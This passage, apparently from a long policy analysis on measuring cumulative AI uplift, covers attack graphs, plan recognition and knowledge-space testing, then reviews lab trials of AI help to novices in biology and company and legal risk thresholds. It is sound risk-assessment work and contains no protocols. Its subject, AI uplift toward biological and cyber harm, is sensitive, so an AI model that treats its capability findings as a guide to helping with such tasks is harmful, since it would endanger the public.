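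which cannot be a probability. The denominator should be 0.41, the probability of doing both well, and the answer is then 0.99. The mistake is in the formula and not in the idea of a Bayesian attack graph. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, propose efficient algorithms that calculate the probabilities exactly.

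Poolsappasit and colleagues demonstrated their method on a test network of eight machines with two hypothetical incidents. The incidents turned an expected gain of 622 units into an expected loss of 398, but the researchers had made up the values of the gains and losses. The demonstration gives a good reason to recalculate after an incident, but no evidence that the probabilities match what attackers do.

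### Working out what someone is trying to do

Plan recognition is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with inferring people's goals from their actions. It starts from a library of plans, each of which breaks a goal into steps. A plan requires all its steps, like an AND node, and a goal can have several alternative plans, like an OR node. The library also records which steps must come before others. The library usually covers many goals, whereas an attack tree has only one.

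Goldman, Geib and Miller, in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (1999), based their version on how people carry plans out. At any moment there are some steps that a person's earlier steps have made possible, and the person chooses one of them. Maraist, Geib and Goldman, in *On plan recognition and parsing*, describe a later system of this kind called PHATT. It builds every combination of goals and plans that could explain the observed steps, and gives each explanation a probability. The formula is roughly

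$$P(\text{explanation and observations}) = \prod_i P(G_i) \times \prod_j \frac{P(r_j)}{k_j}$$

where $G_i$ are the goals in the explanation, $r_j$ is the choice of plan behind the $j$th observed step, and $k_j$ is the number of ways the person could have continued at that point. To find the probability of one goal, add up the explanations that include it and divide by the total for all explanations.

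Suppose the library contains two goals, each with a starting probability of 0.1. Bread requires flour and yeast, pancakes require flour and eggs, and a shopper can buy them in any order. An observer sees the shopper buy flour, and then eggs:

| | Bread only | Pancakes only | Both | Probability of bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After flour | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| After flour and eggs | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.03 |

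After the shopper buys eggs, a count of prerequisites would still put them halfway to making bread. Under plan recognition, bread is unlikely, because a shopper who wanted to make it could have bought yeast next but didn't.

The answer depends on which plans the library contains. If the shopper wants flour for papier-mâché and the library contains only plans for making food, the calculation will still divide all the probability between bread and pancakes. If no combination of plans fits the observations, Maraist and colleagues' algorithm fails. The number of explanations can also grow quickly, since each new step may fit several plans. Their own system, Yappr, saves work by storing only the remaining steps and subgoals in each explanation, not the whole tree.

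*Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) describes a program that can infer steps the observer didn't see, whereas most early work on plan recognition assumed that the observer saw every step. If a loaf comes out of the oven, the observer can infer that someone kneaded dough, even if nobody saw it happen. A half-empty bag of flour is also evidence. The program adds unobserved steps wherever the plan library requires them and lists every sequence consistent with the observations. In one example, two observations and a limit of three unobserved steps left nine possible sequences, and the two leading goals were equally likely.

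The limit on unobserved steps caps how far the person can have progressed. If an observer has seen one step and can have missed at most two others, the person cannot have finished a four-step plan. Geib and Goldman assume that the observer knows this limit and that every observation is true and in the right order, though they think later versions could relax these assumptions. It is hard to see how an observer could set the limit for a learner, because the unobserved steps include everything the person learned before anyone was watching.

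Plan recognition estimates what people are trying to do, which can differ from what they are able to do. A skilled baker may have no intention of baking, and a keen beginner may not yet be able to make a decent loaf. The probabilities it produces therefore don't measure how many of the prerequisites someone has met.

### Knowledge states

Education has the most developed theory of what a person already knows. Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced knowledge space theory in 1985 because they thought test scores were too coarse. The SAT, an American college admission test, scores each student from 200 to 800 in steps of ten, so it has only 61 possible results, and two students with the same score may know different things.

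The theory replaces the score with a list. Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, define a learner's knowledge state as the exact set of problem types that the learner has mastered. Not every set is a possible state, because some skills depend on others. In one of their examples there are four skills and 11 possible states:

$$\emptyset,\ \{a\},\ \{b\},\ \{c\},\ \{a,b\},\ \{a,c\},\ \{b,c\},\ \{a,b,c\},\ \{a,b,d\},\ \{a,c,d\},\ \{a,b,c,d\}$$

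The other five of the 16 sets are missing because $d$ requires $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$. For example, $d$ might be mending a puncture, $a$ might be taking off the tyre, and $b$ and $c$ might be two ways of finding the hole: listening for the leak and holding the tube under water.

That is an AND node with an OR node below it. The connection holds for any family of states in which combining two states gives another state in the family. Koppen and Doignon (1990) report that the original 1985 paper matched every such family with exactly one system of prerequisites, "a slight variant of AND/OR graphs".

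Unlike an attack tree, knowledge space theory distinguishes between meeting the prerequisites for a skill and having the skill. A cyclist in state $\{a, b\}$ has all the prerequisites for mending a puncture, so a structure function would mark $d$ as reached. In knowledge space theory, $\{a, b\}$ is a separate state in which the cyclist is ready to learn to mend a puncture but hasn't yet learned.

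Doignon and Falmagne add two conditions to make such a family a learning space. First, if one state contains another, a learner must be able to get from the smaller to the larger by mastering one thing at a time. Second, if a learner can master something now, they must still be able to master it after learning other things. The second condition resembles coherence in a tree, but it concerns what someone can learn next rather than whether they have reached a goal.

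A learning space gives a compact summary of what someone knows, because two sets of problems, called the outer and inner fringes, always identify their state. The outer fringe contains the problems the learner is ready to learn next. The inner fringe contains the most advanced problems they have mastered, meaning those that could each be removed to leave another possible state. For a cyclist in state $\{a, b, d\}$, the outer fringe is $\{c\}$ and the inner fringe is $\{d\}$. In *Assessing Mathematical Knowledge in a Learning Space*, Falmagne, Cosyn and colleagues describe an algebra student whose state contains 134 problem types but can be specified by nine in the outer fringe and five in the inner fringe.

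### Finding the state with a short test

ALEKS, an online teaching system that millions of students have used, applies this theory to school and college subjects. Its beginning algebra course had 250 problem types and around ten million possible states when Falmagne and colleagues studied it around 2007. A test took only 30 to 35 questions, because each answer is also evidence about problems that aren't on the test.

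The test first assigns each state a likelihood. It then poses the problem for which the student's chance of success is closest to 50%. A correct answer raises the likelihood of every state containing that problem and lowers the likelihood of the rest, and a wrong answer does the reverse. The test stops when little uncertainty remains and no question would be informative, and it reports the most likely state.

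In the puncture example, suppose that nobody makes careless mistakes and all 11 states are equally likely. Seven states contain $a$, six contain $b$, six contain $c$ and three contain $d$. Since $b$ and $c$ are closest to 50%, the test picks one of them at random. Suppose it asks about $b$, and the cyclist can do it. Six states remain, and exactly half of them contain $c$, so the test asks about $c$ next. If the cyclist can't do that, the remaining states are $\{b\}$, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,d\}$. If the test then asks about $d$ and the cyclist succeeds, the state must be $\{a,b,d\}$, which means the cyclist can take off a tyre ($a$) even though the test never asked about it.

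Students make careless mistakes, so ALEKS changes the likelihoods of states without ruling any out. The state it reports can include a problem that the student got wrong. In an arithmetic example with 108 problem types and 57,147 states, the test took 24 questions. Even if students made no mistakes, it would take at least 16 yes-or-no questions to reliably distinguish that many states.

To check the results, Falmagne and colleagues used 210,102 algebra tests, each with an extra question that did not affect the result. They compared the student's answer with the one that the reported state predicted:

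| Prediction from the student's state | Answered correctly | Answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Student has mastered the problem | 70% | 30% |
| Student has not mastered the problem | 13% | 87% |

The odds of a correct answer were therefore about 16 times higher when the state contained the problem. The average correlation between prediction and answer was 0.67 across the 204 problems with enough data. Falmagne and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 70% and 87% to careless mistakes. This seems plausible, although some of the gap could come from crediting students with things they did not know. Four of the five researchers worked for the company behind ALEKS.

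Students usually mastered the problems that ALEKS classified them as ready to learn. Across more than 1.5 million attempts, 92% of the students who started the median problem went on to master it, and the figure was at least 80% for four fifths of the problems. However, ALEKS offers students only problems from the outer fringe, so there is no success rate for problems they were supposedly not ready for.

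This is much better evidence than exists for any of the security methods, but it comes from willing learners studying a well-mapped syllabus. Mapping it took months. Experts spent many hours answering questions about which problems depend on which, sometimes inconsistently, and the developers then used students' results to correct the map. When students' answers to a problem were hard to predict, that suggested the map was wrong or the problem was unclearly worded. For a task that few people have ever completed, developers would have no such results to use for corrections.

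ALEKS also chooses the questions, and students usually want to show what they know. A chatbot's developer sees questions that the user chose, which may be about something the user doesn't know, something they want to check or their child's homework.

### What a record of questions leaves out

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, built a counter for AI accounts that tracks which components on an expert-written list each user has obtained across separate conversations. A record of what an account has received can differ from what its user knows in both directions. Suppose that a bicycle repair needs four skills, and that five cyclists' accounts contain the same good answers about the same three:

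| Cyclist | Skills the cyclist has | Skills gained from the AI system | Can do the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic checking some facts | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Beginner who learned from every answer | 3 | 3 | No |
| Beginner who also borrowed a book | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Beginner who has since forgotten two answers | 1 | 1 | No |
| Reader who understood none of it | 0 | 0 | No |

If the record only ever left out skills that a person had, it would give a lower limit on their capability, because a plain tree is coherent, meaning that gaining a skill never reduces capability. But people forget and misunderstand things, so the record can also include skills they lack, and the lower limit is no longer guaranteed.

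Prior knowledge is hard to detect because a question can be evidence for it or against it. A cyclist who asks what a spoke key is probably doesn't own one, but a cyclist who asks why a wheel still wobbles after they tightened the spokes on one side has probably already used a spoke key. Geib and Goldman reason about unobserved steps in the same way. The second cyclist may have high coverage, but we can't tell from the record how much of it is uplift.

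People also learn from books, videos and friends, and an account may have more than one user. If a family shares an account, the record may cover all the prerequisites of a task that no single member could do. Falmagne and colleagues faced a similar problem because some students took the test at home and might have had help. They argue that the data are still legitimate because the test would measure the combined knowledge state of the student and the helper, which is also a possible state. That defence is reasonable when testing the theory, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants to know what the student knows.

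Forgetting takes longer to show up. Once a student masters a problem in ALEKS, Falmagne and colleagues count it as mastered "at least for the present" and use a later test to check. Without a later test, an analyst could give each answer an expiry date, like the one on the bus ticket described earlier. That date would be harder to set than the ticket's, because people forget at different rates, depending partly on whether they practise.

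A user may not understand an answer even when it is correct and the skill can be taught in words. ALEKS checks understanding by setting a new version of the problem. One type of word problem has about 28,000 versions, so remembering an earlier answer is not much help. A chatbot conversation usually ends with the answer, without such a check. A user who comes back and applies the answer correctly to a new case has given some evidence of understanding. If the user doesn't come back, we can't tell whether they completed the task themselves or had someone else do it.

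## Whether knowing the steps means completing the task

Even a complete record of what someone knows would not show whether they can do the task. Researchers can find that out only by having people attempt it. In the largest such test so far, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's capabilities in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people with AI were ahead at nearly every step but were no more likely to finish.

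### The Active Site trial

The trial, which ran from June to August 2025, randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help.

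The study had 39 four-hour sessions. Both groups took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but received no other instruction. Participants were given a goal for each task, had to work out the method themselves, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each result came from.

There were five tasks: a warm-up, three core tasks (called A, B and C here) and an extension. The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives the rates for the separate tasks:

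| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% |
| Extension | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row compares four people with five. The ratio between the groups is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three quarters. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Task A came closest to significance, and the AI group also completed it about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on task A was significant (80% against 62.5%), but excluding those who dropped out loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

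The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Other people expected more too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. Their median forecasts were:

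| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 forecasters with a strong record | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists made the worst forecasts, although they presumably knew most about the work. Perhaps they had forgotten what it is like to be a beginner, but the groups of forecasters were small, so the difference may be due to chance. After learning the result, the median respondent expected the AI group's rate to be 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, which is a reason not to rely on those figures.

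### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure would have been with enough people.

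The estimate of 1.42 is for a single task. For completing all three core tasks, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is higher than the observed 0.79 because the model also uses data from the tasks where the AI group did better. An analyst who cubed 1.42 to account for the three required tasks would get $1.42^3 \approx 2.9$, more than twice the model's estimate.

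Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At 21 of these, all but the final step of task B, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the other group. Active Site's summary divides the work differently and gives the count as 16 of 17. If each step were an independent coin toss, the AI group would lead at 21 or more of the 22 about once in 180,000 tries.

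They are nothing like separate coin tosses, because the same people take them in order. An early lead carries forward even if AI gives no further help. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 100 people try to bake a loaf with a chatbot and 100 without:

| | With chatbot | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Start a loaf | 90 | 60 |
| Make the dough | 60 | 40 |
| Shape it well | 30 | 20 |
| Bake a good loaf | 6 | 6 |

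The chatbot group led at three of the four steps, but the chatbot helped only with starting. In both groups, two thirds of those who started made the dough, and half of those shaped it well. At the last step the chatbot group did worse, with 20% succeeding against 30% in the other group, perhaps because the extra people who started were less able. Something similar may explain part of the trial's result, since more of the AI group began the tasks.

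A better test is how far each person got in each task. Hong and colleagues estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI users tended to get further. That is decent evidence that AI gave some help with the steps, but it is much weaker than "21 of 22" makes it sound.

Progress through the steps is still not evidence that people will finish. About 53 people in the AI group completed task A, and four of them, or 8%, completed all three core tasks. In the other group, five out of 42 did, or 12%. A lack of progress is informative, because someone who has not completed task A cannot have completed all three, but most people who completed task A completed only one or two of the tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, since the trial stopped after eight weeks, but there are no later data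 to test it.

The trial also shows the effect of dependence between steps. If the three core tasks were independent, the completion rates would be

$$0.69 \times 0.16 \times 0.18 \approx 2.0\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.55 \times 0.18 \times 0.12 \approx 1.2\%$$

with the AI group ahead. The actual rates were several times higher, and the order was reversed. One reason is that participants had to succeed at task A before trying task C. Another is that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. About 14 people in the AI group completed task C, compared with nine in the other group, but only four of the 14 completed everything, compared with five of the nine. With numbers this small the reversal may be luck. Even so, an analyst who knew every figure for the separate tasks would have predicted the wrong winner.

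Hong and colleagues had allowed for some dependence when planning the trial. Their assumed rates for the internet group were 53%, 58.5% and 42%, which multiply to 13%. Assuming a moderate correlation between tasks A and C raised this to 18.8%.

### Steps marked complete by mistake

Before the hands-on part of task B, participants had to choose the right combination of items from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 people in the AI group requested items and 56 of them requested the right ones. Since only 12 went on to complete the task, the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

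In November 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They found that many people had requested several items, with the right ones somewhere among them, and had then used the wrong ones. Going by what people used in their last attempt, the numbers were:

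| | People |
|---|---|
| Requested items | 60 |
| Used the right combination | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed task B | 12 |

So 23 of the 56 people marked as making the right choice had not made it. Someone who empties a kitchen cupboard has the ingredients for bread, but this is poor evidence that they know the recipe.

The correction also suggests that more of the difficulty lies in choosing correctly and less in the hands-on stage. The success rate at the hands-on stage rises from 12 out of 56, or 21%, to 12 out of 29, or 41%. Rodriguez and his co-authors say only that it could be as high as 41%, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This is an optimistic guess, since those who chose correctly may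 also have been more careful in the laboratory.

The mistakes often came from the AI models, which frequently gave wrong advice about task B, even on the part that needed no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had themselves noticed that the AI group made its first requests sooner than the internet group but did no better at requesting the right things, which was a sign of this problem.

The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. This suggests that a new trial could find more uplift, although better advice would not necessarily help novices complete more tasks.

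The trial tested AI models from mid-2025. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the trial's figures are not an estimate of what AI adds now. No comparable laboratory trial with newer models appears to have reported results by early December 2026, and the SecureBio and RAND researchers still described such trials as yet to come.

Trials are slow compared with the pace of new models. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies released four leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model.

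### On the bench and on the screen

A smaller laboratory study had come out a little earlier. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. They had two attempts at a task that took three days:

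| | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the result | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These differences amount to one or two people, and experts helped participants who got stuck, so the study shows little about what novices can do alone. In the last row, one person in each group passed the checks on all three days but failed the final test. A tree made of those daily checks would have marked the goal as reached for both of them.

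Romero-Severson and colleagues think studies like theirs should describe how AI helps or misleads people rather than aim for statistical significance. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could process images and speak repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. They also recommend dividing a task into parts and letting everyone attempt each part, even after failing an earlier one. This would show how people who fail early do at the later steps, which the Active Site data can't show because some people gave up before reaching them.

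The effect of AI looks much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and typically did one long computing task each, either with or without AI.

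Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, though this is less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Even with AI, most of the novices' answers were wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, points out that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it.

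Both studies used models of about the same age, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference between the computer-based and laboratory results. One likely reason is that success was defined differently. A computer-based test ends with an answer, whereas people in the laboratory had to carry the answer out and then do the same for every other part of the task. A test can also award marks for each correct answer, while Active Site's main measure gave no credit for completing only two of the three core tasks.

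Another reason is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. Novices in a laboratory have to notice for themselves that something is wrong, decide what to ask and judge whether the reply makes sense. They often do this badly even in on-screen tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone frequently scored higher than novices using it.

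The Active Site participants don't seem to have got the most out of AI either. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, and people who used AI more were not noticeably more successful at task A. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

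The gap extends beyond beginners. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Romero-Severson and colleagues believe that a person untrained in biology usually lacks skill more than knowledge. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) complain that discussions of bioterrorism often neglect tacit knowledge, although they accept that information technology has partly eroded it.

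Professionals can also fail for lack of tacit knowledge. The Nature editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) recalls that for about twenty years, laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire and suspected that the Russians were wrong. If specialists with good equipment can be stuck for that long, a beginner with a chatbot might be stuck for longer.

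In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people overstate this protection and that safety assessments relying on it create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who succeeded at complex chemical work, and argue that AI can put into words much of the knowledge such projects need. They also talked with three AI models from 2024 and judged the models' guidance on a demanding laboratory task to be accurate.

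This is good evidence that people can sometimes get past the barrier. It is weaker evidence about how often they do, because we can't tell from a successful case how many others tried and failed, and nobody in the study followed the AI's guidance in a laboratory.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty, which seems the more useful argument. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic laboratory skills can't be rare. But those students had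 teachers, so the figure doesn't show how quickly people learn alone.

The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. More than half the internet group completed task A, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, and five people completed all three core tasks without a teacher or AI. But more than nine in ten people in each group did not complete all three, despite having a fully equipped laboratory and 156 hours to work in it.

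A shortage of skill does not by itself explain why AI helped so much less at the bench. Suppose a good loaf requires both knowing the method and having the skill:

$$P(\text{loaf}) = P(\text{knows}) \times P(\text{skill} \mid \text{knows})$$

If a chatbot raises the share of beginners who know the method from 20% to 80%, and 5% of those who know it have the skill, success rises from 1% to 4%. The lack of skill keeps both rates low but doesn't change the fourfold ratio between them, so a smaller ratio must have another cause. The chatbot's advice may be wrong, as it often was in task B. People without it may find most of what they need anyway, which is quite likely with eight weeks and YouTube. Or those who learn the method only because of the chatbot may be less skilled than those who would have learned it without one. The laboratory estimate is too uncertain, and the tasks too different,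 to say how much each of these contributed.

If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a tree whose basic steps are all pieces of knowledge lacks a required branch. Someone could have every piece of knowledge in it and still be unable to do the task, so the tree lacks Under-Match, the property that completing the steps achieves the goal. It could still show that a person is not ready, provided it includes every way of doing the task. Analysts could add the missing branch, but they could rarely tell from a record of conversations whether someone had completed it.

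If Brent and McKelvey are right, the tree still has a branch for skill, but a determined person might complete much of it. Full coverage of the knowledge would then be a more serious warning, and a judgement that someone lacks the skill could be out of date within weeks. Jia and her co-authors' estimates suggest replacing the single step called "tacit knowledge" with several, since kneading dough and working out why a new recipe keeps failing take very different amounts of practice. The analyst would then need to know which of those skills the task requires, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

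Automation could change the tree again. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments from written requests and run the equipment. The skill then becomes an OR node, because a person can either do the work or have access to a laboratory that does it for them. For now, that alternative depends on other people's skill, because staff built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the breakdowns. The study did not test whether novices could use the laboratory.

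## Thresholds for intervention

A company or government has to decide when to intervene even if nobody can say exactly how much an AI model adds to what people can do. It can base the decision on what the model can do, how much harm is likely to follow, or what an individual user has learned. Suppose a cycling club gives its members an AI repair assistant. With a capability threshold, the club introduces safety checks once the assistant can talk a beginner through a brake repair. With a risk threshold, it introduces them once it expects faulty repairs to cause more than one crash a year. With an individual threshold, it checks a member's work once that member has learned enough to service brakes.

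Evidence about one of these may be of little use in judging the others. For example, the risk stays low if the assistant explains brakes perfectly to members who leave all their repairs to a shop. An estimate of crashes across the club doesn't show which member will cause one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, adds two more kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds depend on how much computing power went into training a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. Outcome thresholds depend on how much AI would help to bring about a particular harmful scenario. The Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct kind, but says risk is too hard to estimate reliably. It reports that companies mostly use capability thresholds for cyberattacks. It also lists cumulative uplift as an open question, but uses the term for small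 amounts of help to many novices, not help to one person over many uses.

### How companies word their thresholds

The main companies use similar language about uplift but differ on who receives it and what they compare it with. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its current form, version 3.4, in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has "High" and "Critical" levels for each type of risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, which are the minimal capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. The Google DeepMind wording in this table dates from September 2025:

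| | Who gets the help | Compared with | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team | The best AI models of 2023 | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI: known biological or chemical threats (High) | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them |
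| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated | "Sufficient uplift" for extra harm "at severe scale" |

Thresholds that use words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "sufficient" leave the amount of uplift to whoever applies them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (100 in a million) or all of them.

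A few companies have used numerical thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that the AI company Magic set its cyber threshold partly at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on important cyber tasks but later dropped it.

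The choice of baseline can matter more than the adjective used to describe the uplift. Suppose 10% of beginners could bake a good loaf with the tools of 2021, and each new chatbot raises the figure by four percentage points. If the threshold is an uplift of ten points over 2021, the third chatbot crosses it. If each chatbot is compared only with the previous one, none ever crosses it, even when most beginners can bake. The Berkeley researchers warn that comparing new models with earlier ones can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. Comparing a new model with what is already available does help show how much a company would achieve by withholding it, which may be very little if the old chatbots stay on sale.

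When a company intervenes also depends on how sure it must be before it acts. A company that acts when it cannot rule out a capability will act much earlier than one that waits for proof, even if their thresholds are worded identically. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a model that could act on a user's behalf, without definitive evidence that the model met the biological threshold. In 2026 the company said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, then concluded that Astra did reach that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework.

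In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels to deal separately with capabilities that are approaching a threshold. These levels lead it to assess and reduce risks that have become significant but are still below the critical level.

Anthropic has changed what follows when a model crosses a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their users won't become significantly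 more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer whose model crossed the capability threshold would then have to assess risk, which is harder to measure than capability.

### What the law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and experts do not agree on what they are, as Jackson and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

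California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and safeguards. These developers count a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Those figures set a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability.

The companies keep their own definitions alongside the legal ones. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so an event that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California's law but not under Anthropic's policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules.

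### The Berkeley network

The Berkeley researchers want to replace fixed cut-offs with probabilities. They object that companies treat a model as risky above a certain level and safe below it, often without saying whether they mean a novice or an expert attacker. Their proposal, published in January 2026, breaks a threshold written in words into measurable variables and joins these in a Bayesian network. The final node might have four states: low, medium, high and intolerable. The network recalculates the probability of each state as test results, incident reports and expert estimates arrive.

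Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain money or passwords. The variables include how convincing the messages are, how well AI tailors them to each victim, how much of the work it automates and how many attacks occur. The model also includes nodes for defences, so better filtering can offset better AI. An analyst could vary one input at a time to see which does most to make the risk intolerable.

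Some of the evidence on phishing shows how hard it would be to assign values to the tree's nodes. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, the same rate as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. AI therefore multiplied the success rate by 4.5 for a criminal who would have sent ordinary messages, but didn't raise it for an expert, though it might save the expert a lot of time. Recorded phishing attacks also roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. An analyst can't tell from that figure alone how much of the rise to attribute to AI, since ChatGPT appeared only about halfway through the period.

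The researchers acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Because nobody has a dataset of intolerable outcomes, they suggest partial checks, such as whether the network fits known patterns of attack, omits important variables or would have predicted later incidents. They also accept that statistics cannot determine which risks are intolerable and that society must decide. Even with the network, somebody has to choose how probable an intolerable outcome must be before a company delays a release.

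### From an uplift result to a yearly risk

Luca Righetti of GovAI has tried to convert an uplift result into a change in risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Suppose a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task by ten percentage points, and experts judge that it also gives satisfactory help with planning. Righetti estimates what this would do to the risk from six quantities:

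- How many people there are of each type, such as specialists and science graduates
- What share have the technical ability
- What share existing defences would stop
- What share would try in a given year
- What share of attacks would start an epidemic
- How many people would die if one did

The results, with 90% ranges in brackets, are:

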